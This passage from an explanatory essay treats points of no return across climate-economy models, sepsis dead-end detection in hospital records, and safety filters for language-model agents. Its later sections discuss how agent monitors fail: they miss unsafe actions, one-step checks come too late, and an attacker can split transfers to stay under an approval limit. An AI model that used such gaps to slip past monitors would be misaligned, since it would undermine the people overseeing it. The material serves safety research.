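There are good reasons to stay in a lake. The people who live through the bad period of a crossing may not be the ones who benefit, and the crossing may fail halfway. Heitzig and colleagues mention a rapid change to a carbon-free energy system that temporarily lowers welfare in poorer countries. But staying is also dangerous when it depends on work that could be interrupted, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth instead of cutting emissions, which is another of their examples. If a crisis interrupted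 that work, the climate would change quickly and catastrophically.

The mathematics doesn't determine which of these is better. According to Heitzig and colleagues, the precautionary principle of avoiding the worst favours the shelter, while a preference for stable conditions favours staying in the lake. The rules "avoid the worst" and "never leave the acceptable region" therefore lead to opposite choices here, although they sound alike.

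The dilemma is harsher when there is a deadline. Kittel and colleagues call a lake *time-unlimited* if management can hold the system there indefinitely, and *time-limited* if it can't. The time-unlimited part is Viab(Lake), and the rest of the lake is time-limited. Someone in a time-limited lake can stay in K forever only by moving into a backwater. No route leads from a backwater to a shelter, so choosing to wait means depending on management permanently.

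An agent that obeys the rule never to leave K will let this deadline pass. It breaks no limit and stays in the viability kernel, which includes the backwaters. But after the deadline, someone must manage the system forever. Neither the kernel nor the irrecoverable set marks that point, so anyone who regards permanent dependence as a catastrophe needs another boundary, the edge of Capt(Shelter).

### Carbon, output and knowledge

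Kittel and colleagues applied the scheme to a small model of the world with three variables. A is the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level, in billions of tonnes. Y is the world's yearly economic output, in dollars. S is knowledge about renewable energy, measured by how much renewable energy people have produced so far, with older production gradually counting for less. Time is in years.

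dA/dt = E − A/50

dY/dt = (β − θA)·Y

dS/dt = R − S/50

Emissions, E, come from fossil energy, and R is the yearly production of renewable energy. Total energy use is proportional to Y, and the fossil share of it is 1/(1 + (S/σ)²). This share falls as S grows, because renewables become cheaper with use. The constant σ is the amount of knowledge at which renewables cost the same as fossil fuels. Basic growth, β, is 3 percent a year. Climate damage, θA, reduces growth and stops it when A reaches 350.

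In the desired set, carbon must stay below 345, which corresponds to about 450 parts per million (ppm), and output must stay above 40 trillion dollars, roughly its level in 2000. One policy, *low growth*, halves β to 1.5 percent. The other, the *energy transition*, halves the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels by lowering σ. The starting point is a rough estimate for about 2015, with A = 240, Y = 70 trillion and S = 0.5 trillion gigajoules.

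At that point renewables supply only about 1.5 percent of the model's energy, and knowledge fades faster than people gain it. The energy transition roughly doubles the share, which is just enough for knowledge to grow. Running the equations forward gives approximately these results:

| Policy | Carbon limit (345) | Output limit (40 trillion) | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Broken after 22 years, peak about 440 | Kept | A fossil economy with A = 350 and Y = 48 trillion |
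| Energy transition only | Broken from year 23 to year 62, peak about 390 | Kept | A renewable economy |
| Low growth only | Kept, peak about 330 | Broken after 50 years | A fossil economy with A = 175 and Y = 24 trillion |
| Both for 30 years, then the energy transition with output held near 52 trillion | Kept, peak about 335 | Kept | A renewable economy, after about a century |

A manager can also respect both limits without giving up fossil fuels, by switching low growth on and off. Rapid switching has the same effect as a basic growth rate between the two settings. At 2.7 percent, the economy settles at A = 315 and output of about 44 trillion dollars, more than a third below the starting level. Any rate between about 2.5 and 2.95 percent works, but the manager has to keep the rate in that range forever.

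### Whether the starting point is a lake

To map the regions, Kittel and colleagues transformed each unbounded variable to lie between 0 and 1, with the starting point in the middle, and rescaled time so that the system moves at a similar speed everywhere. They then ran Saint-Pierre's algorithm on a grid. The shelter contains states with so much knowledge about renewable energy that fossil fuels fall out of use without intervention. The backwater contains states in which renewables can no longer compete, even with the strongest policy, but the manager can still limit growth.

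They placed the starting point between the two, in a time-limited lake. On their map, humanity could reach the shelter only by temporarily breaking the carbon limit, and it would lose that option if it waited too long. In the table above, the energy transition alone takes this route and stays above the limit for about four decades. The route that never breaks a limit leads to a permanently smaller economy.

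Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, gave the same model to a learning agent. The agent didn't know the equations and learned by trying policies and collecting rewards. It found routes from the starting point to the shelter that stayed inside both limits. The grid computation had ruled out such routes. The agent had to use both policies at the start, then drop low growth at the right time, before output reached its limit. The last row of the table is a simple version of such a route. It shows that the route exists in the model, though it keeps output about a quarter below its starting level for most of a century.

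So the starting point is in a glade, and the dilemma came from the grid. Kittel and colleagues accept that their classification depends on the resolution. They also note that the algorithm approaches capture basins from inside, so a coarse grid can leave out states that belong. Because a glade is part of a capture basin, some of its states can be mislabeled as a lake. An agent that relied on this map would have had to choose between two bad options when it could have avoided both.

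The learning agent's behavior also depended on its reward. When Strnad and colleagues rewarded it for its distance from the limits, it always ended up heading for the renewable economy. In other runs it received one point for every step inside the limits, which is close to a plain instruction never to leave K. Some of those runs also reached the shelter, but others settled in the backwater, close to the limits. There the agent followed its instruction perfectly, but it had to keep managing forever and could no longer reach the shelter.

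### How large the regions are

Kittel and colleagues measured each region's size as its share of the grid points and plotted how the shares change as the policies get stronger or weaker. With the standard policies, the glade is a thin layer beneath the shelter. A stronger energy transition enlarges it considerably, because the system can then reach the renewable economy from more states without breaking a limit.

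The backwater depends on low growth. If the manager can reduce basic growth only to 2.7 percent instead of 1.5, the backwater is smaller, since the manager can't brake hard enough to save some of the states. If the lowest possible rate is above about 2.95 percent, the backwater disappears and eddies take its place. The economy can then return to K again and again but can't stay there. (On the grid this change appears at about 2.8 percent, another error of resolution.)

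The squeezed scale gives more room to states near the starting point than to distant ones. A different scale would change these shares, so they are not probabilities.

The position of the limits can matter more than the policies. Without management, the fossil economy comes to rest at A = 350, just 5 above the limit of 345. Both figures stand for about 450 ppm. Kittel and colleagues chose θ so that growth stops at that concentration and set the limit there too, but they converted it to 350 for the first and 345 for the second. If the limit were 355, the resting point would lie inside K with a small shelter around it, and a fossil economy could stay acceptable without management. Similarly, in the plant example, the lake becomes a second shelter when Heitzig and colleagues lower the required cover from 0.65 to 0.45.

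### Planetary boundaries and a closing window

The carbon limit comes from the *planetary boundaries*, which researchers led by Johan Rockström proposed in 2009. These are limits on nine processes, including climate change and the loss of living ecosystems. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* explains that the boundaries are buffer zones placed before a critical threshold, so crossing one doesn't mean the threshold has been crossed. According to *A role for cities in sustaining Planetary Health*, researchers now judge that humanity has crossed seven boundaries, up from six until recently. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries*, which adds limits on harm to people, reports that humanity has exceeded seven of the eight boundaries that could be quantified globally.

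If these boundaries define K, the world is already outside it, so a rule never to leave K is no help. The starting point in Kittel and colleagues' model is inside K only because they use the looser climate limit of 450 ppm. The concentration was already 400 ppm, above the stricter limit of 350 ppm.

Heitzig and colleagues propose treating the published boundaries as the edge of K and computing further boundaries from them. The edge of the manageable region would be the "foresighted" boundary, and the edge of Capt(Shelter) would be the "no-regrets" boundary. Neither can be written as one number for each process, because how much carbon is safe depends on how much renewable knowledge there is. The computed boundary is therefore a curved surface.

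It can also be far from the visible limit. Mathias, Anderies and Janssen (2017), in *On our rapidly shrinking capacity to comply with the planetary boundaries*, computed which states of the world would allow the concentration to stay below 550 ppm until 2100. They used DICE, a well-known model of the climate and the economy, and assumed that the share of emissions the world avoids can at most double every five years. They compared three dates for leaving the baseline path:

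| Effective policy begins | Lowest possible peak | Minimum cut in emissions by 2055 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 440 ppm | 33 percent |
| 2025 | 495 ppm | 35 percent |
| 2035 | 538 ppm | 46 percent |

If effective policy begins after 2035, the concentration passes 550 ppm in every case. The point of no return therefore comes decades before the concentration reaches the limit. Being able to cut emissions faster later helps only partly. Mathias and colleagues found that raising the maximum increase per five-year step from 20 to 40 percent saved more states than raising it from 40 to 100 percent.

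They also asked whether the concentration could return to 350 ppm by 2100. Starting from 2010 conditions, it couldn't, even when they tripled the maximum speed of the emissions cuts. It became possible only when they added a new control, technology that removes carbon from the air at a rate of up to 10 percent of baseline emissions. Even then, emissions had to leave the baseline by 2020, and the technology has to be working by 2075, with few routes remaining if it arrives after 2060. The technology is also expensive and unproven at that scale, and a kernel that includes it is no more reliable than the technology itself.

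### What more variables cost

Mathias and colleagues used six variables with 11 values each, which gives about 1.8 million states. In each five-year step, the manager could choose among 121 combinations of policies. Over the 18 steps to 2100, this allows about 3 × 10³⁷ sequences of policies, far too many to try. Working backward requires checking each state with each combination only once per step, or about 4 billion checks in all.

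Longer periods therefore add much less computation than extra variables do. Doubling the number of steps doubles the computation, but adding a seventh variable with 11 values multiplies it by 11. Eleven values per variable is also very few, and halving the spacing between them would multiply the number of states in the six-variable model by about 48.

Learning agents don't need a grid. Strnad and colleagues also trained theirs on a model with seven variables, including population, global temperature and three stores of carbon. A single experiment took an hour or two on an ordinary notebook computer. The agent found acceptable routes in this model too. Early in training, it often did nothing between years 20 and 60, which seemed safe until carbon exceeded its limit after year 100. It learned to act early only after many more attempts. Some routes that seemed to have settled crossed a limit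 much later, so the researchers ran the simulations for up to 500 years.

The method wasn't reliable, though. With still more training, the agent succeeded less often, perhaps because its memory had filled with uneventful later years and lost the early ones that mattered. Random errors in its observations could also make it perform much worse.

When a learning agent finds a route, it shows that the starting state is recoverable, at least in the model and for as long as the simulation runs. A failed search can't show that the state is irrecoverable, because the agent may have searched badly. A forbidden region drawn from failed searches will therefore probably include states from which a better search would have found a route.

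### What three variables can say about the Earth

In the model, lakes and backwaters can arise from a few plausible assumptions, and the order of policies can matter as much as their strength. The model can't be used to determine which region the Earth is in, because it assumes that temperature responds instantly to carbon and that output can grow without end, and it leaves out how output is divided between rich and poor.

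Several numbers in the model are guesses. Kittel and colleagues found no reliable source for how quickly knowledge about renewables fades, so they used the length of a working life. They also halved their estimate of existing knowledge to be cautious. Otherwise, renewable knowledge would grow from the start without any policy.

The model also has a single manager who can change the whole world's policy at any moment. In reality, two hundred governments have to agree first, often without knowing where the threshold is, so they may not be able to follow a route that the manager could.

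## Sepsis patients and treatment dead ends

The lake and climate studies derive the boundary from equations. Doctors have no equations that predict how a very sick patient will respond to the next dose of a drug, but they have records of thousands of earlier patients, including many who died. If researchers can find an irrecoverable set in such records, the builders of AI agents might be able to do the same with records of past failures.

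In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. It causes an estimated 11 million deaths a year worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*. Doctors in intensive care treat these patients with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). But MIT News' *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good* reports that too much fluid in the early hours of severe sepsis can increase the risk of death.

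In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) define a *medical dead end* as a state from which the patient dies whatever treatment follows. D in the six-state system is a dead end in this sense. The opposite is a *rescue state*, from which some course of treatment is certain to lead to recovery. Most patients are in neither. A patient with a 1 percent chance of survival under the best possible care is not in a dead end. Hospital records show when a patient died, but Fatemi and colleagues point out that nothing signals when the patient entered a dead end, which may have happened many hours earlier.

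### One estimate for death and one for recovery

The method, *dead-end discovery*, uses reinforcement learning to estimate two value functions. A value function gives the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and the best actions afterwards.

The first function, Q_D, uses a reward of −1 when the patient dies and 0 at every other step, with no discount for delay. Its value for a treatment is therefore the negative of the lowest probability of death achievable after that treatment. If Q_D is −0.3, the patient has a 30 percent chance of dying even if every later treatment is the best one. The second function, Q_R, uses a reward of +1 when the patient recovers, so its value is the highest achievable probability of recovery.

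If every stay ends in either death or recovery, Q_R always equals 1 + Q_D, so the second function adds no information. But the method's estimates of the two contain errors, so Fatemi and colleagues raise a warning only when both estimates look bad.

The algorithm learns backward, much like Doyen and De Lara's computation, but it learns from the transitions in the records instead of starting from known probabilities. A death first lowers the value of the last treatment before it, then the values of earlier treatments, unless a better option was available in between.

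### A cap on risky treatments

The *treatment-security rule* limits how often a policy may choose a treatment. If the treatment leads to immediate death or a dead end with probability at least λ, the policy may choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, if a treatment has an 80 percent risk, the policy may choose it at most 20 percent of the time.

Nobody can apply this rule directly, because the records don't identify the dead ends. Fatemi and colleagues proved that it is enough to keep the probability of choosing a treatment at or below 1 + Q_D. The proof splits the lowest achievable probability of death into three parts:

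−Q_D = F + P + M

−Q_D equals F + P + M, where F is the probability of immediate death, P is the probability of entering a dead end, and M is the probability of avoiding both but dying later despite the best care. Since M can't be negative, −Q_D is at least F + P, so the cap, 1 + Q_D, is never higher than the rule allows.

In the example, F + P is 0.8. Suppose the other 20 percent of patients still have a 25 percent chance of dying later. Then M is 0.05, Q_D is −0.85 and the cap is 15 percent, stricter than the 20 percent the rule requires.

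The proof also works for estimated values if they err on the pessimistic side, but the guarantee can fail if an estimate is too optimistic. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that the kind of network they use often overestimates values.

The rule caps how often each treatment can be chosen without comparing it with the alternatives, a weakness the proof doesn't address. Suppose the best of 25 options has an 80 percent risk and the other 24 each have a 90 percent risk. The rule then requires the doctor to choose a worse treatment at least 80 percent of the time, which raises the overall risk from 80 to at least 88 percent. If all 25 had a 98 percent risk, the caps would add up to only 50 percent and the doctor couldn't comply, even by giving nothing, because that is one of the 25 options. The rule makes sense while safe options exist, but it fails close to the boundary. In their hospital study,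 Fatemi and colleagues used the values to raise warnings and left the choice of treatment to doctors.

### What the hospital records showed

The records came from one hospital in Boston and covered 19,611 patients with sepsis from 2001 to 2012, of whom 1,881 died. Fatemi and colleagues used up to 72 hours of each stay, split into four-hour steps with 44 measurements per step. They grouped the treatments into 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. One neural network condensed each patient's history into 64 numbers, which served as the state, and two others estimated Q_D and Q_R. The test group had 2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors whose records were not used in training.

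A treatment received a red flag if its estimated risk of death was at least 25 percent and its estimated chance of recovery was at most 75 percent. A state received a red flag if the median estimates across its 25 treatments met the same conditions.

| Hours before the end of the record | States flagged, non-survivors | States flagged, survivors | Given treatments flagged, non-survivors | Given treatments flagged, survivors |
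|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 20.1% | 0.5% |

The flags raised few false alarms but also gave few early warnings. Four hours before the end, 78 percent of the patients who died had no red flag. A looser yellow flag, with thresholds of 15 and 85 percent, covered roughly another 18 percent of them. In their first eight hours, 89.3 percent of the patients who died had no flag.

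Fatemi and colleagues also looked at the hours around the first flag, red or yellow, in 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors with long enough records. The estimates began to fall four to eight hours before the flag. At that time, the treatments doctors gave scored well below the five safest of the 25 options, even for patients who later recovered. If the estimates are right, better treatments were available.

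In *Raising High Risk-aware in Hemodynamic Treatment with Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues applied the method to 7,792 patients with septic shock, a more severe condition in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. About a quarter of them died. The method flagged 8.3 percent of the treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before death, compared with 0.7 percent for survivors. These patients came from the same hospital, so the result doesn't show that the method works elsewhere.

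### Earlier warnings

Q_D is an average, so it can hide a small chance of a very bad outcome. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the whole range of outcomes and scored each treatment by the average of its worst cases, such as the worst tenth. They also added a penalty to stop the networks from overrating treatments missing from the data.

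They tested this version on 6,188 patients from the same hospital, 13.5 percent of whom died. On average, it raised flags ten hours earlier than the 2021 method. It was also better at telling patients who died from those who survived, scoring 0.79 rather than 0.66 on a standard measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Either change alone raised the score to about 0.77.

This works better as an alarm than as a definition of a dead end. Each patient either dies or recovers, so if a treatment has a 10 percent risk of death, the worst tenth of its outcomes are all deaths. An exact calculation would give it a score of −1, the same as certain death. The trained networks produce smoother estimates, but the score is still designed to rate moderate risk as much closer to hopeless than it is.

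### Were the flagged patients beyond help?

In theory, Q_D is −1 for every treatment in a dead end. The red flag requires only −0.25, and only for the median of the 25 treatments, so 12 could look much safer. Fatemi and colleagues chose the thresholds that best separated survivors from non-survivors. They used the median because the networks' estimates for rarely used treatments can be very wrong, and the highest of 25 estimates is likely to be one of the wrong ones. But whether a state is a dead end depends on its best treatment, so applying the definition directly would require the highest estimate, which they trusted least.

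The records make it much easier to refute a dead end than to confirm one. If one patient recovers from a state, that state was not a dead end. If 50 patients in the same state receive the same treatment and all die, the true chance of survival with that treatment could still be almost 6 percent (at the usual 95 percent confidence level), and the other treatments would still need to be checked.

The more serious objection concerns untried treatments. Suppose doctors have tried 24 of the 25 options in a certain state, and every patient died. From the same data, an algorithm initialized to treat untried options as fatal will label the state a dead end, while one initialized to treat them as safe never will. Fatemi and colleagues note that the pessimistic assumption preserves their guarantee but may produce more false alarms. A neural network has no explicit starting assumption for each case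 and instead extrapolates from other patients and treatments.

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) describes a method that keeps a learned treatment policy close to situations that the records cover. This is a reasonable precaution when choosing a treatment, but it can't establish that a patient is beyond help, because treatments outside the records would also have to fail.

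The 25 options cover only doses of fluid and vasopressors, not antibiotics, surgery or dialysis. "Whatever treatment follows" therefore means "whatever doses of fluid and vasopressors follow, with the rest of the care as this hospital usually provided it". A new drug would add an option, and some states that had been dead ends would no longer be, but records from before the drug existed could not show which ones.

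### Sicker patients get different treatment

Doctors give more drugs to patients who are doing badly. Yang and colleagues found that non-survivors had received clearly higher doses of fluids and vasopressors, which they attributed to the patients' more complex conditions. When many deaths follow high doses, an algorithm may wrongly attribute deaths caused by the illness to the doses.

Fatemi and colleagues reply that survivors and non-survivors had similar estimated values and similar organ failure scores until shortly before the first flag. They conclude that the two groups were not inherently different and that treatment may have played a role. This is some evidence, but it is weaker than it seems because they aligned the patients at the moment their estimates crossed the same threshold, which partly explains why the estimates were similar just before it. Doctors at the bedside also notice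 things that the 44 measurements leave out. The estimates fell just as doses rose sharply, which could mean that the treatment did harm or that doctors were responding to patients who were getting worse.

Some deaths also follow a decision to stop treatment. Fatemi and colleagues count the last recorded point as death even when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to end. They support their findings with notes from three patients' charts, and in all three the family or staff discussed or planned a change to comfort care. These patients may well have been beyond help, but we can't tell from the records what continued treatment would have done. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) reports that treatment models can learn to copy the withdrawal of treatment during comfort care.

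If doctors withdrew treatment from patients flagged as being in a dead end, those patients would die and the next set of records would seem to confirm the flags. Fatemi and colleagues warn that nobody should use the method on its own to deny treatment, and that even a red flag is not a mathematical dead end.

Later work has found further problems with learning from hospital records. *medR* (2026) found that a learner trained only on whether patients lived or died did poorly, because robust patients can survive bad care and very sick ones can die despite good care. Dead-end discovery also learns only from final outcomes. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, got the best and most stable results with steps of one or two hours instead of the usual four. Averaging over four hours can hide whether a patient's blood pressure fell before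 or after a change of dose. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found in a simulated trial that fixed time steps can produce policies that adapt poorly when decisions come at irregular times. Tests on past records divided into the same steps don't reveal the problem.

Fatemi and colleagues did not test their method at another hospital or ask clinicians to assess its advice, and they left causal questions to later work. Killian and colleagues also make no causal claims about treatments. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of AI models that predict how patients will respond to treatment, still calls for tests on new patients before relying on a policy learned from such records.

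### Learning from many failures

Even with these limits, dead-end discovery found a real pattern without needing equations. Long-lasting red flags were far more common among patients who died. But the method needed examples of deaths to learn from. The training data included 1,509 patients who had died, and survivors were so much more common that Fatemi and colleagues still added extra examples of the final steps before death to every batch.

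The method also needed patients who resembled each other, so that records of one patient's death could help protect another. A catastrophe that can happen only once provides neither. Before it happens, the records contain no failure, and Q_D never receives a reward of −1. The boundary then depends on what the algorithm assumes about untried actions. If it assumes they are safe, it will find no danger anywhere, and if it assumes they are fatal, it will forbid everything new. After the catastrophe, the records contain a failure, but there are no later cases to protect.

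Simulated catastrophes could supply the missing examples, but their value would depend on the simulator's accuracy. Near misses are real events, but because the system recovered, they show only that particular states were not dead ends, not how much further the system could have gone before reaching one.

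## Language-model agents that drive and shop

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) apply the viability kernel to agents that perceive the world through text. They used simulators to teach a small language model where the points of no return lie for an agent that drives a car and for one that manages a shopping cart. Simulators can produce as many catastrophes as the model needs to learn from without hurting anyone.

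Developers often surround such agents with *guardrails*, programs that check an agent's output and block whatever looks dangerous. Most guardrails evaluate only the output itself and can only refuse. Refusing works when someone asks for bomb-making instructions, but if an agent driving a car toward an obstacle refuses to steer, the car will crash. Pandya and colleagues therefore wanted a guardrail that evaluates an action by its later consequences and replaces any action it blocks with a better one.

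### The best achievable worst moment

The *failure margin*, ℓ, measures how far a state is from failure. It is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. For the car, ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For the shopper, it is the budget minus the cart's total.

A single bad moment is enough for failure, so Pandya and colleagues score each course of action by the smallest margin it ever reaches. The *safety value function* gives the score of the best course available:

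V(z) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s(t)) ]

Here s(t) is the true state of the world at step t, and z is the agent's internal summary of what it has recently read and done. The safe set contains every z for which V(z) is at least zero. When the summary identifies the true state, this set is the viability kernel. When V is negative, every course of action ends in failure. A summary may fit several true states, as in the earlier description that merged C and D. Pandya and colleagues mention this harder case, but for simplicity they assume each summary stands for one state.

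A *safety filter* uses the value function to supervise another agent. When the agent proposes an action, a monitor estimates Q, the value of taking that action and then acting as safely as possible. If Q is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a fallback policy replaces it with the action that has the highest Q. The filter needs no access to the agent's inner workings, and it intervenes only when the proposed action would make failure unavoidable.

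Unlike a plain kernel, the value function can still be used to choose between actions once failure is unavoidable. Suppose the margin in the six-state system is 1 in A, B, C and D, −1 in E and −5 in F. From C, the lowest margin is −1 on the route through E and −5 on the route through D, which reaches F. The fallback policy therefore goes to E, from which the system can recover.

But the function measures how bad the worst moment is, not how long the failure lasts. If E is a severe but brief failure with a margin of −5, and F is a milder but permanent one with a margin of −1, the same policy goes to D and then stays in F. To prevent this, someone would have to give irreversible states a lower margin, which requires knowing which states those are.

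Another problem is that the method averages the values of the states an action might lead to. An action with a 99 percent chance of leading to a value of 1 and a 1 percent chance of leading to −10 has an average of 0.89, so the filter allows it. A positive value is therefore a weaker assurance than membership in a guaranteed kernel, or even in a stochastic kernel with a high probability threshold.

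### A cart that is lost before checkout

In the shopping simulation, the agent has to bring a cart of up to ten items within a $50 budget. It can remove at most five items before checkout. Pandya and colleagues judge only the total at the end, because a cart that starts over budget would otherwise fail immediately.

With n removals left, the lowest total the agent can reach is the present total minus the n most expensive items. If that is more than $50, the cart is lost. For example, suppose the ten items cost $20, $18, $16, $14, $12, $11, $10, $10, $9 and $8, which adds up to $128. Removing the five most expensive leaves $48, so the agent can still succeed. Whether it can after one removal depends on which item it removes:

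| First item removed | Total afterwards | Lowest possible total at checkout | Best final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $108 | $48 | +$2 |
| $10 | $118 | $50 | $0 |
| $9 | $119 | $51 | −$1 |
| $8 | $120 | $52 | −$2 |

Removing the $8 item brings the total closer to the budget, but it is a point of no return because the agent's four remaining removals can't reduce the total enough. Some carts can't meet the budget even with all five removals. Ten items at $11 each come to $110, and the agent can only reduce that to $55.

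These carts are lost only because the simulation forces a checkout. If the agent could leave the shop without buying anything, it could save every cart.

Pandya and colleagues tested eight starting carts. Their guardrail, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, kept seven within budget. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, also kept seven within budget without fine-tuning. Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, also without fine-tuning, succeeded with five, four and five carts respectively. In one run, the eight-billion-parameter model removed items but left more expensive ones in the cart for checkout. The guardrail beat its own base model by only two carts out of eight, which is weak evidence that the fine-tuning helped.

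### How well the guardrail drove

The driving test is more informative because Pandya and colleagues could compute a near-ideal answer for comparison. The car moves at a constant 10 metres per second along a 90-metre track with two round obstacles. Every half second, the agent reads a description of the car's position and surroundings and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight, but it can't brake.

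A car that can't brake could stay safe forever by driving in circles, since its turning circle fits on the road. Pandya and colleagues therefore added the end of the track as a target. Their guardrail learns the set of states from which the car can reach the target without failing on the way. This set is a capture basin rather than a kernel.

They first let each system drive the whole way by itself:

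| Driver | Reached the end safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with exact knowledge of the car's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| The guardrail, trained on text descriptions | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdicts about single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 22.8% | 76.8% |
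| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 22.3% | 72.5% |

The last four were the general-purpose models available to researchers in 2025, with no training for this task, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models could do. The comparison with the driver that had exact knowledge will stay useful for longer, because it shows that a small model can learn most of a safe region from text alone, at least in a world with three state variables.

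The guardrail was much worse as a monitor than as a driver. Pandya and colleagues treat "safe" as the positive verdict and check each verdict by letting the guardrail's own fallback policy try to recover after the proposed action. The true-negative rate of 0.56 means that the monitor flagged 56 percent of the actions from which the fallback policy failed to recover and approved the other 44 percent. But it rejected only 1 percent of the actions from which the best recovery policy could have kept the car safe. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the guardrail overestimates its own ability to recover.

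The monitor tends to miss necessary interventions rather than make unnecessary ones. For a region that an agent must never enter, that is the worse error, because a missed intervention can be final, while an unnecessary one only takes a little time. If the misses were independent, the monitor would catch three actions that need intervention in a row only about 18 percent of the time. Rejecting more actions would not be enough alone. GPT-5 flagged 92 percent of the unsafe actions in its own runs, but it also rejected 94 percent of the recoverable ones.

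### Why checking the next step is too late

Pandya and colleagues also used their guardrail as a filter around other Llama models and compared it with LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail from Meta. They retrained LlamaGuard for driving on 200,000 examples, each labelled by whether the next state was a failure.

Such a monitor misses the point after which the car can no longer avoid an obstacle. The obstacles have a radius of 10 metres on the scale of the text descriptions, and the car's turning radius is 12 metres. If the car is heading for the middle of an obstacle and turns in a smooth curve, it must start turning at least √(22² − 12²) − 10 ≈ 8.4 metres before the edge.

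Suppose the car is 10 metres from the obstacle and the agent proposes going straight. A monitor that checks only the next state approves, because in half a second the car will be 5 metres from the obstacle and undamaged. The monitor raises its alarm only when the car reaches that point, where every option, including turning, ends in a crash.

In the tests, LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it responded to danger by ending the simulation just before the crash. It didn't help more cars reach the end of the track. Pandya and colleagues then gave it a fallback policy trained to copy the driver with exact knowledge. That policy reached the end in 81.9 percent of runs when it drove the whole way, but it barely helped when LlamaGuard triggered the switch, because by then it was too late to avoid a crash. The researchers' own guardrail had the highest success rate with every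 model it supervised, although they had trained it only once.

OpenAI describes a similar shift in supervising models that work alone for hours or days. Many safety controls block or approve individual actions, but with such models the whole sequence of actions matters.

### Advice that a driver may ignore

In a further experiment, the guardrail could only advise a human driver, played by another language model. In one version, the driver had no special instructions. In the other, it followed advice only when the advice sounded very urgent, and otherwise did something different from what the guardrail recommended.

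When the guardrail spoke up only if the driver's intended action looked unsafe, the results were:

| Driver | Success without advice | Success with advice | Failure without advice | Failure with advice | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Follows only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

The advice helped both drivers, but the driver who needed urgency still failed in most runs. Pandya and colleagues had given the adviser the correct steering choice in its instructions, so the experiment tests how well the adviser can persuade a driver, not whether it can work out what to do.

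An agent that advises a driver has a smaller safe region than one that drives, because a route to safety counts only if the driver will take it. The boundary therefore depends on the driver's character, and the same car in the same place may be recoverable with one driver but not with another. Training on outcomes also rewards whatever wording persuades the driver. With the reluctant driver, the guardrail stressed the danger of the obstacle and wrote the recommended action in capitals. This is harmless when the advice is right, but a monitor that misses 44 percent of unsafe actions will sometimes give wrong advice.

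### Agents that drift

The car and the shop follow fixed rules, and each run is short. An agent that a company uses for months can gradually change its behaviour, for example after a model update or a change in the requests it receives. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) treats this *behavioural drift* as movement towards the edge of a viable region. The states in its system describe the agent's behaviour, not the outside world.

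Marín and Chaudhary's region has three limits. The agent's recent pattern of tool calls and transactions must stay close to a reference pattern. The system must block requests at similar rates for different groups of people. The part of the system that adjusts its own thresholds must remain stable. They combine the distances to these limits into an index between −1 and 1, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and fit a straight line to the last 50 values to estimate when the index will reach zero.

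This estimate can be far too late, as the paper's own example of a loan agent shows. The gap between the rates at which the system blocks two groups grows steadily, and its limit is 0.25. After 300 applications, the gap is 0.156 and the index is 0.76, and the index's trend line reaches zero about 1,219 applications later. But at that rate of growth, the gap passes its limit after about 180 more applications. Unfairness alone could never bring the index to zero. Even with the lowest possible score on the fairness limit, the index would fall only to about 0.35 if the other two limits stayed healthy.

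Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that the index can hide the failure of a single limit, so they also check each limit separately. They call the estimate conservative because it is an upper bound on the time left, but a cautious warning would need a lower bound.

The index also misses some dangers. In another example, an attacker stays below a $5,000 approval limit by sending five transfers of $4,800 to the same account. The index barely moves from 0.91, so a separate rule that looks at the whole series has to block the last transfer.

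When the agent nears the edge, the control system may tighten its thresholds, leave them alone or stop the agent. It may never loosen them, so an attacker cannot trick it into relaxing them. Marín and Chaudhary prove that the viability kernel under these rules is never empty. They add the stopped states to the viable region, and since stopping is always allowed, the system can always stay in the region by stopping.

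The paper describes the theorem as deliberately weak, and it would also apply to a car at full speed. The theorem guarantees that the system always has a permitted move, but the model leaves out what happens after a stop. The paper supports the rest of the framework with worked examples and a comparison with published failures, and leaves quantitative tests for later. It is therefore an open question whether tightening the thresholds can keep a real agent inside the region.

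### When stopping is safe

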